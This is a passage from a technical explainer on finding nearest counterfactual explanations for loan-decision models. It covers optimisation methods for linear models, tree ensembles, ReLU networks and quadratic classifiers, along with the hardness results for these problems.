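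In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each 0-or-1 variable. Choosing the switches that reach a required score at the smallest total distance is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Linear programs and convex quadratic programs can be solved in polynomial time, but mixed-integer programs have no such guarantee. The solver still gives an exact answer if it finishes. If it stops early, the lowest remaining bound limits how much nearer the true optimum could be than the best solution found.

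In practice, the loss often matters little for linear models. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. They also describe newer uses of such programs, including SOGAR, a 2026 method that divides refused people into subgroups and finds one shared change for each subgroup. A lender could use this to check which groups would have to change the most to be approved.

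### Staying close to the data

A counterfactual can satisfy every limit and still be implausible. Maragno and colleagues showed this with a linear support vector machine trained on German credit data. Without limits, the nearest counterfactual for one applicant had a negative credit amount. After they added limits, one counterfactual changed only the applicant's age, a result they considered unlikely to describe a real person. Artelt and Hammer also found that most of the nearest counterfactuals for handwritten digits still looked like the original digit, although the model classified them as a different one.

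One remedy keeps the program linear. Maragno and colleagues require the counterfactual to be a weighted average of real examples x_i with the requested label:

x' = Σ_i λ_i x_i, with Σ_i λ_i = 1 and every λ_i ≥ 0

These averages form the convex hull of the examples. On the FICO data with logistic regression, this constraint lowered the share of unchanged features from 88% to 72%. The hull can also include regions with no examples. If the bank's good borrowers are either young high earners or older people with little debt, the hull includes profiles halfway between the two groups, even if no borrower has such a profile. A suggested remedy is to group the examples into clusters and use a separate hull for each.

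Artelt and Hammer instead require a minimum density, p₀. They estimate the density of the requested class with a Gaussian mixture model, a weighted sum of bell-shaped components. The region where such a sum exceeds p₀ is generally not convex, so they require a single component to reach p₀ by itself. The sum is at least as large as any of its parts, so the full density is then high enough too. For a component with weight v, mean m and covariance matrix S, taking logarithms gives

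(x' − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x' − m) ≤ 2 ln(v/p₀) − d ln(2π) − ln det S

The right-hand side is constant, and the points satisfying the inequality form an ellipsoid, which is convex. One solves a separate problem for each component and keeps the nearest result, as with the prototypes of a learning vector quantization model. Each problem is convex but no longer a linear or quadratic program, because the new constraint is quadratic.

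For the loan model, suppose that borrowers who repaid have an average income of 45 thousand euros, a debt of 8 thousand and 5 years in the job, with standard deviations of 15, 4 and 2 and no correlations. Let the ellipsoid contain the half of them closest to the average. The first applicant's nearest counterfactual, with an income of 55 thousand euros and only 2 years in the job, lies outside. To reach the nearest point inside, she would have to earn 21 thousand euros more and stay in the job about ten months longer, which raises the distance from 1.67 to 1.80.

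The increase is usually much larger on real data. These are the median Manhattan distances for softmax regression:

| Data set | Nearest counterfactual | With the density constraint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 1.80 | 4.06 | 2.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 36.74 | 110.10 | 3.0 |
| Wine | 5.19 | 49.59 | 9.6 |
| Breast cancer | 33.26 | 81.47 | 2.4 |
| House prices | 5.00 | 9.54 | 1.9 |

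The computing time rose only slightly, for example from 30 to 70 milliseconds. Part of the increase in distance comes from a strict threshold. Artelt and Hammer set p₀ to the median density of the training examples in the requested class, so about half of those examples would fail the test. A lower threshold would give nearer counterfactuals.

Another drawback of a strict threshold is that different models can have the same counterfactual. By a theorem in the same paper, if a model correctly classifies the nearest point that is dense enough for the requested class, the constraint on the prediction is redundant, so every model that classifies this point correctly has the same counterfactual. The experiments are consistent with this. A decision tree and softmax regression had the same median distance of 4.06 on the iris data, and distances of 115 and 110 on the digits. Such a counterfactual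 describes typical members of a class but shows little about how this particular model classifies. An applicant who wants to contest the bank's decision is better off with the nearest counterfactual, found without the density threshold.

### Changes that cause other changes

Density constraints reflect which combinations of features are common, but not how changing one feature affects the others. They therefore do not answer the objection that a counterfactual holds everything else constant.

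Wachter and colleagues reply that a counterfactual explanation describes what a decision depends on, which need not match how the world works. They give the example of someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. That trust would be lower if the person had a different star sign, even though star signs have no effect on honesty. Similarly, the bank's model would approve a file with an income of 55 thousand euros, however the applicant got the money.

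That is enough to contest the decision, but to act on the explanation she needs to know what else will change. Wachter and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that one could calculate changes in income and career together to keep the counterfactual realistic.

If the bank knows how one feature affects another, it can add that effect as a constraint. Maragno and colleagues require an affected feature to change by exactly as much as the changes in its causes imply. In the earlier example, where another year in the job raises income by 3 thousand euros, this gives the linear constraint δ₁ − 3δ₃ = 0. The constraint also prevents income from changing for any other reason, so the bank may want to add a variable for raises that the applicant negotiates herself. Non-linear effects are harder to add. In the German credit example, a neural network learned how a loan's duration affects its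 amount, and the program needed 0-or-1 variables to represent the network.

Such variables can also describe a change of employer, which would reset the applicant's years in the job. Suppose she can get a raise of at most 5 thousand euros where she works now. Let z be 1 if she changes employer and 0 if she stays, and let M be a large number:

δ₁ ≤ 5 + M·z

x'₃ ≤ M·(1 − z)

If she changes employers, she loses 0.4 points for her two years in the job and needs 35 thousand euros more income, at a total distance of 3.33. If she stays, she can take the raise of 5 thousand euros and either pay off 8 thousand euros of debt or wait four more years, at a distance of 2.33. In the nearest counterfactual, she now stays with her employer, whereas the original one required 25 thousand euros more income and did not include the effect of a new job on her score.

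## Models with curved or piecewise boundaries

A single linear or quadratic program can search one convex region with flat sides. With many models, the inputs that lead to loan approval form several such regions or a region with curved sides, so a search that starts in the wrong place can stop at a local minimum that isn't the nearest counterfactual. If the region is a union of flat-sided pieces, the same programs still work inside each piece, but the number of pieces can make this difficult.

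### One program for each leaf of a tree

A decision tree is a series of tests in which each answer determines the next test. The last answer leads to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with this tree:

1. Has the applicant been in the job for at least five years? If so, grant the loan.
2. If not, is the income at least 45 thousand euros? If not, refuse.
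3. If it is, is the debt at most 8 thousand euros? If so, grant the loan, and otherwise refuse.

The first applicant has an income of 30 thousand euros, a debt of 12 thousand and two years in the job, and fails the first two tests. Two leaves correspond to loan approval, and each covers a box in feature space.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada find the nearest point in every leaf with the requested label and keep the best. The method is exact because every point belongs to exactly one leaf. When each test uses a single feature, as here, the search inside a leaf needs no solver. A feature keeps its value if the leaf allows it, and otherwise moves to the nearest value that the leaf does allow. With features divided by their MADs, the results are:

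| Leaf | Change | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five years | Job +3 years | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Higher income and lower debt | Income +15,000 euros, debt −4,000 euros | 2 | 1.41 |

Inside a leaf, the nearest point is the same under both distances, but the solution to the whole problem can differ. In the table, the solution is three more years in the job under the Manhattan distance, and more income and less debt under the Euclidean distance. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada mistakenly conclude that the whole problem also has the same solution under either distance.

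Oblique trees test combinations of features, such as whether income minus twice the debt is at least 20 thousand euros. Each test on the way to a leaf contributes one linear inequality, so a linear or quadratic program can find the nearest point in the leaf. Oblique trees usually have few leaves, and the programs are small. On images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, computing an explanation took 40 milliseconds on average under the Euclidean distance and 580 milliseconds under the Manhattan distance.

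Some tools avoid optimisation by returning the nearest example in the data that already has the requested label. On the digits, this raised the average squared Euclidean distance from 0.63 to 53.5. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada froze 47% of the pixels, no example qualified. They also tested Feature Tweaking, a 2017 method whose inventors, Gabriele Tolomei and colleagues, believed it was optimal for a single tree. On census data it found a valid counterfactual in only 28% of cases, although one always existed.

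The search also produces alternatives without extra computation, since the best point in each of the other leaves is a counterfactual too. Our applicant could see both rows of the table and choose between them.

### Forests have too many pieces to list

A random forest trains many trees on random variations of the data and combines their votes. Its prediction depends on which leaf the applicant reaches in each tree, so each piece of the requested region is an overlap of leaves, one from each tree. A forest of 100 trees with 32 leaves each has more than 10^150 such combinations. Most of them have no overlap, but there are far too many combinations to check.

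Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, let a mixed-integer program select the combination. They treat the applicant's path through a tree as one unit of flow that enters at the root and leaves through a single leaf. Let y_v be the flow through node v, and let λ_d be 1 if the path turns left at depth d and 0 if it turns right:

y_root = 1

y_v = y_left(v) + y_right(v) for every node v with a test

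Σ y_left(v) ≤ λ_d, over all nodes v at depth d

Σ y_right(v) ≤ 1 − λ_d, over all nodes v at depth d

Earlier programs had a 0-or-1 variable for every leaf. One variable λ_d for each depth is enough, because a path passes through only one node at each depth. When every λ_d is 0 or 1, only one branch stays open, so the flows must also be 0 or 1. A tree with 32 leaves needs five such variables, and the whole forest needs 500.

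The paths through different trees must also be compatible. An applicant cannot have an income above 45 thousand euros in one tree and below 35 thousand in another. Suppose the forest tests income at 35, 45 and 60 thousand euros, and no income exceeds 100 thousand. The program then builds the income out of four intervals:

income = 35 μ₀ + 10 μ₁ + 15 μ₂ + 40 μ₃, with 1 ≥ μ₀ ≥ μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ ≥ 0

A path that requires an income of at most 45 thousand euros sets μ₂ to zero, while one that requires a higher income sets μ₁ to 1 and makes μ₂ slightly positive. The μ variables can take fractional values, so a feature with hundreds of thresholds adds no 0-or-1 variables of its own. The votes are weighted sums of the flows into the leaves, and the last constraints require the requested class to win.

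Under the Manhattan distance, the objective is linear in the μ variables and the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic. Counting the changed features requires more 0-or-1 variables. In Parmentier and Vidal's experiments, minimising either distance was slightly faster than minimising the number of changed features.

The choice of distance affects sparsity less here than in a linear model. Each piece is a box, so under either distance the nearest counterfactual in a given box changes only the features that fall outside the box's range, each just enough to bring it inside. The choice of distance can still affect which box is nearest.

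For forests of 100 trees with five levels of tests, computing an explanation under the Manhattan distance took between 0.5 and 3 seconds on average on eight data sets. An older mixed-integer program exceeded the 15-minute limit on two of them. Feature Tweaking was no faster on most of the data sets, and its counterfactuals were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as far away as the nearest ones.

Forests often make arbitrary predictions where there are few data, and an exact search readily finds counterfactuals in these regions. On credit card data, none of the nearest counterfactuals looked like a typical member of the requested class. Parmentier and Vidal measure how typical a point is with an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. An isolation forest is also made of trees, so it can be included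 in the same program. Requiring a typical counterfactual raised the average distance on these data from 0.03 to 0.56, while the time rose only from 1.0 to 1.5 seconds.

### Faster searches, and maps made in advance

Newer methods use the fact that a forest's prediction does not change when income moves within one interval. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature a single whole-number variable, the number of the interval that contains its value. It solves the problem with constraint programming, which repeatedly removes values that can no longer be part of a solution. For example, if a path requires an income above 45 thousand euros, the solver immediately removes the lower intervals, which may rule out leaves in other trees.

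Before the search starts, the method stores the distance from the applicant to each interval in a table. It therefore works for any distance that is a sum of separate terms for each feature, including the weighted Manhattan and squared Euclidean distances. The Mahalanobis distance does not fit this table because the amount that changing one feature adds to the distance depends on the changes to the other features.

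Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared constraint programming with three alternatives on ten data sets. The first was Parmentier and Vidal's mixed-integer program. The second, a 2020 method by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, searches by repeatedly checking whether a set of logical conditions can be met. The third, a 2025 method by Raevskaya and Lehtonen, translates the problem into logical clauses, some of which must hold, while breaking any of the others adds to the distance. Constraint programming did best overall. Raevskaya and Lehtonen's method was particularly good for forests in which each tree casts one whole vote, and the mixed-integer program remained competitive when its setup time could be spread over many explanations.

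All these methods start again for every applicant. In *Counterfactual Maps*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) instead do most of the computation once per forest. They first convert the forest into an equivalent list of non-overlapping boxes, each with one label. They then arrange the boxes with the requested label in a search tree, where each node stores a box that encloses all the boxes below that node.

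To explain a decision, the program starts from the top of this search tree and always opens the node whose enclosing box is nearest to the applicant. Nothing inside a box can be nearer than the box itself, so once the nearest unopened box is at least as far away as the best counterfactual found so far, that counterfactual is provably optimal and the search can stop. This is branch-and-bound, with distances to boxes as the lower bounds in place of linear programs.

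The times below, in seconds, are for forests of 100 trees with five levels of tests:

| Data set | Mixed-integer program, 1,000 explanations | Making the map | Map, 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,143 | 557 | 45 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 619 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Home credit (FICO) | 1,273 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Diabetes | 42,983 | 468 | 32 |
| Seeds | 5,069 | 120 | 8.5 |

A map is worth building only if the bank needs many explanations from the same forest. The threshold was about 500 explanations on the breast cancer data and 11 on the diabetes data. The map for the diabetes forest also takes about 3.2 gigabytes of memory. Numerical features with many thresholds produce the most boxes, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the depth of the forest. The home credit data were easy because they contained only categories and yes-or-no features, but a bank that uses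 exact incomes is unlikely to have only those kinds of features.

Searches under the Manhattan distance took slightly longer than under the Euclidean distance, because the distances to the enclosing boxes were less informative.

The Manhattan distance also let two exact methods return different counterfactuals for one benign breast tissue sample. The mixed-integer program and the map each found a counterfactual at a distance of 8, and the two had three changes in common. The map's counterfactual also raised the score for uniformity of cell shape from 2 to 5, while the mixed-integer program's raised it only to 3 and raised the score for normal nucleoli from 1 to 3. The two would not tie under the Euclidean distance, which is 4.24 for the map's counterfactual and 3.74 for the mixed-integer program's. Khouna and colleagues point out that the search could list every box at the smallest distance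 instead of returning the first one it finds.

### Networks made of flat pieces

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum a of its inputs and outputs the larger of a and 0. If we know which units are on (a above zero) and which are off, the network is a linear function of the applicant's data. Each pattern of on and off units defines a flat-sided piece of the input space, which one linear or quadratic program can search.

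To see how this creates false minima, return to the original scoring model and add one such unit, which gives a bonus for long service:

score = 0.04 · income − 0.10 · debt + 0.20 · years − 1.4 + 0.30 · max(0, years − 4)

With MAD weights, the search requires solving two linear programs, one with the unit off and one with it on. With the unit off, the applicant stays at four years or fewer in the job, and the best change is still 25 thousand euros more income, at a distance of 1.67. With the unit on, each further year adds 0.50 points, and the best change is 3.2 more years in the job, at a distance of 1.60. The nearest counterfactual is therefore the 3.2 additional years. A local search that had reached the higher income would stop there, because every nearby point where the loan is approved is further from the applicant.

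Wachter and colleagues' networks, with two layers of 20 units, would have about a trillion on-off patterns if the units were ReLUs. Instead of listing them, a mixed-integer program can give each unit a variable z that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Let h be the unit's output, and let L and U be numbers that a can never fall below or rise above, with L negative and U positive. Then the constraints are

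h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a

h ≤ U · z

h ≤ a − L · (1 − z)

The constraints force h to equal a when z is 1 and to equal zero when z is 0. The limits L and U should be as tight as possible. If they are loose, the program that allows fractional z gives a poor lower bound on the distance, and branch-and-bound must explore more branches.

A network with smooth units has no flat pieces, so this method does not apply to it directly.

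### Quadratic boundaries

Some models have curved boundaries that a short formula describes. Quadratic discriminant analysis fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class k, with a mean m_k and a covariance matrix S_k. It predicts the class that is most probable given the person's data. Gaussian naive Bayes does the same but ignores correlations within a class. Class i beats class j when

½ x'ᵀ (S_i⁻¹ − S_j⁻¹) x' + q·x' + r ≤ 0, with q = S_j⁻¹m_j − S_i⁻¹m_i

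where r collects the constants. A learning vector quantization model with a separate matrix for each prototype gives a constraint of the same form, with the difference of two Ω matrices in the middle. With one shared matrix, this term would cancel.

The constraint is convex if the requested class is at least as concentrated as its rival in every direction. Otherwise the requested region can wrap around the rival's. Suppose a bank looks only at income, and that past borrowers who repaid had a mean income of 45 thousand euros with a standard deviation of 20, while those who defaulted had a mean of 30 with a standard deviation of 10. If the two groups are equally common, collecting terms gives roughly

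50 x' − 340 − x'² ≤ 0

This holds for incomes above 41.9 thousand euros and below 8.1 thousand, because the wider distribution has more weight at both extremes. For a refused applicant who earns 20 thousand euros, the nearest counterfactual is to earn 11.9 thousand less. This advice is absurd and, as with the house prices, results from a fault in the model.

The usual method for such constraints is the convex-concave procedure. It writes the constraint as f(x') − g(x') ≤ 0, where f and g are both convex, and only the subtracted g causes trouble. In the example, f is 50x' − 340 and g is x'². The procedure has four steps:

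1. Choose a starting point.
2. Replace g by its tangent at that point, which makes the constraint convex.
3. Find the nearest point to the applicant that meets the new constraint.
4. Repeat from there until the point stops moving.

The tangent lies on or below g everywhere, so any point that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the original one. If the starting point is a valid counterfactual, every later point is also valid and at least as close to the applicant as the one before.

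For an applicant who earns 30 thousand euros, starting from 60 thousand gives 46.6, 42.4 and then 41.9 thousand, which is the nearest counterfactual. Starting from 5 thousand gives 7.9 and then 8.1 thousand, where the procedure stops, nearly twice as far from the applicant's income as 41.9 thousand. Starting from 25 thousand, which is not a valid counterfactual, leads to a constraint that no income can meet. A common remedy is to allow violations of the constraint at first and penalise them more heavily in each round. Trying several starting points makes a bad result less likely but does not rule it out.

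In the example, f is linear, so every round is a linear or quadratic program. In general, f has a convex quadratic term, and each round needs a solver that handles convex quadratic constraints.

### An exact solution for one quadratic constraint

With two classes there is only one constraint, and under the Euclidean distance the problem has an exact solution even if the constraint is not convex. The idea is to introduce a new variable X in place of x'². For the applicant who earns 30 thousand euros, the squared distance is x'² − 60x' + 900, and the problem becomes

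minimise X − 60 x' + 900 subject to 50 x' − 340 − X ≤ 0 and X ≥ x'²

The objective and the first constraint are now linear. The original problem requires X = x'², which is not a convex condition, but relaxing it to X ≥ x'² makes it convex. The relaxed problem has its minimum at x' = 41.9 and X = 1,754. This X is the square of the unrounded x', so the minimum also solves the original problem.

With several features, X is a matrix that stands for the products of every pair of features, and the convex condition is that

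[X, x'; x'ᵀ, 1] is positive semi-definite

The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function of a matrix's entries subject to linear constraints and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove that it has the same minimum as the original problem if the original has only one quadratic constraint and some point satisfies that constraint with strict inequality.

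The program always returns the correct minimum distance, but when counterfactuals tie for nearest, the x' it returns may be wrong. For example, an applicant who earns 25 thousand euros has two nearest counterfactuals, at 8.1 and 41.9 thousand. The program returns the correct distance of 16.9 thousand, but its x' may be the average of the two, 25 thousand, which is the income at which the bank refused her. Recovering one of the two counterfactuals then takes a further calculation.

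The guarantee does not extend to a third class or to limits on the features, because these add constraints. Features that cannot change are not a problem, since they can be replaced with their values. The guarantee also does not cover the Manhattan distance, because the epigraph step adds constraints. In these cases, the semidefinite program still gives a lower bound on the distance, which shows how much the true optimum could improve on the convex-concave procedure's answer. Solving the program takes a lot of computation for large problems, because its matrix already requires 465 entries for 30 features.

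### Nearest neighbours and the shape of Manhattan regions

With Euclidean distance, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier has flat boundaries, so the nearest counterfactual can be found in polynomial time for any fixed k. However, Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when Manhattan distance defines both the neighbours and the size of the change.

This differs from finding the nearest point in a flat-sided region under the Manhattan distance, which is an easy linear program. Barceló and colleagues also use the Manhattan distance for the classifier, which gives its regions a complicated shape.

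Suppose a bank refused one past applicant and gave another a loan. If we measure income and years in the job in MADs from the refused applicant, she is at (0, 0) and the successful applicant is at (2, 1). A new applicant gets the loan if she is nearer to the successful applicant. She needs an income of at least 1.5 if she has no more years than the refused applicant, and at least 0.5 if she has at least as many years as the successful one. Between these two cases, the required income falls linearly from 1.5 to 0.5 as years increase. The resulting boundary gives the loan region an inward corner, so the region is not convex.

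The proof builds on how changing one feature affects an applicant's distances to the two examples. Suppose the refused example's income is 2 MADs higher than a new applicant's, and the successful example's is 3 MADs higher. Raising her income by the first 2 MADs brings her closer to both examples by the same amount, so she gains nothing. The next MAD brings her closer to the successful example and further from the refused one. Any increase beyond that takes her further from both by the same amount, so she again gains nothing.

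A feature therefore has to move a fixed distance before the change has any benefit, and the benefit is limited. Choosing which features to change is like packing a knapsack, where each item has a weight and a value. Barceló and colleagues show how to translate a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete, into a search with k = 1 and only two training examples, one from each class. So the difficulty comes from the number of features. Each feature can lie below both examples' values, between them or above both, which gives up to 3^d flat-sided pieces for d features, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features.

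We can still measure the change by Manhattan distance when the classifier finds its neighbours by Euclidean distance, because the pieces then have flat sides.

(Euclidean boundaries are flat only between points. In the counterfactual maps of forests, where the comparison is between boxes, Khouna and colleagues prove that the boundary between applicants with different nearest boxes can be curved under the Euclidean distance, and consists of flat pieces under the Manhattan distance.)

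Under the Euclidean distance, a large k makes the problem hard instead. To win the vote, the applicant must move near (k + 1)/2 examples of the requested class at once. Barceló and colleagues show that finding a suitable group of examples can be as hard as finding a clique, a set of nodes in a network that are all connected to one another.

Many of the hard cases are manageable in practice. For k = 1, their solvers found explanations in under two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In one black-and-white image of a handwritten 4, changing 13 of the 784 pixels was enough to change its classification to 9.

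### How hard the other models are

In their 2026 overview of hardness results, Artelt and colleagues list single linear models and single decision trees among the few models for which an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in polynomial time. The problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, tree ensembles and even a vote among several linear models. Almost all of these results assume binary features, and the result for linear models depends on how one measures the change. If changing any feature counts equally, one can make the changes that add the most to the score until it is high enough. If each change has a different weight in the distance, the problem becomes a knapsack problem again.

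For ReLU networks under the Manhattan distance, even approximating the smallest distance is hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Lily Weng and colleagues that, unless P = NP, which most experts doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a distance within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of units. For 1,000 units, this factor is about 7.

Artelt and colleagues then prove a much stronger result for the penalty form with yes-or-no features. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour models can guarantee a value within a fixed factor of the minimum, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

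Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. They build a model that takes these values as input and outputs 0 if they satisfy every clause and at least a very large number M if they do not. The requested output is 0. If the formula can be satisfied, the smallest value of the objective is modest, while any input that breaks a clause gives a value of at least M². An algorithm that came within the promised factor would therefore have to find a satisfying input, and so solve 3-SAT.

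In this construction, finding any counterfactual at all is hard, and the distance hardly matters. A bank usually has an easier problem, because it already knows many people to whom its model would grant a loan. Each of them is a counterfactual for the applicant, though perhaps a distant one. The theorem for nearest neighbours also lets k grow with the formula, so it does not conflict with Barceló and colleagues' polynomial search for a fixed k.

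Artelt and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of aiming for the nearest one. For forests of the size in the experiments above, this would give up too much. Methods without guarantees often proposed changes several times larger than necessary, while Parmentier and Vidal's program took less than a minute per explanation on average, and the maps, once built, produced explanations in milliseconds. Vidal and Ferry likewise stress that NP-hard problems can still be tractable in practice, and that exact solutions to smaller cases can show how far a fast method's results are from optimal.

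Before a bank adopts a model, it can test whether a solver can handle it by running the solver on a sample of past refusals. The bank can't determine this from the theorems or published timings. If too many of the refusals take too long to solve, Artelt and colleagues' other suggestion applies, that some kinds of model may be unsuitable where people need exact explanations.
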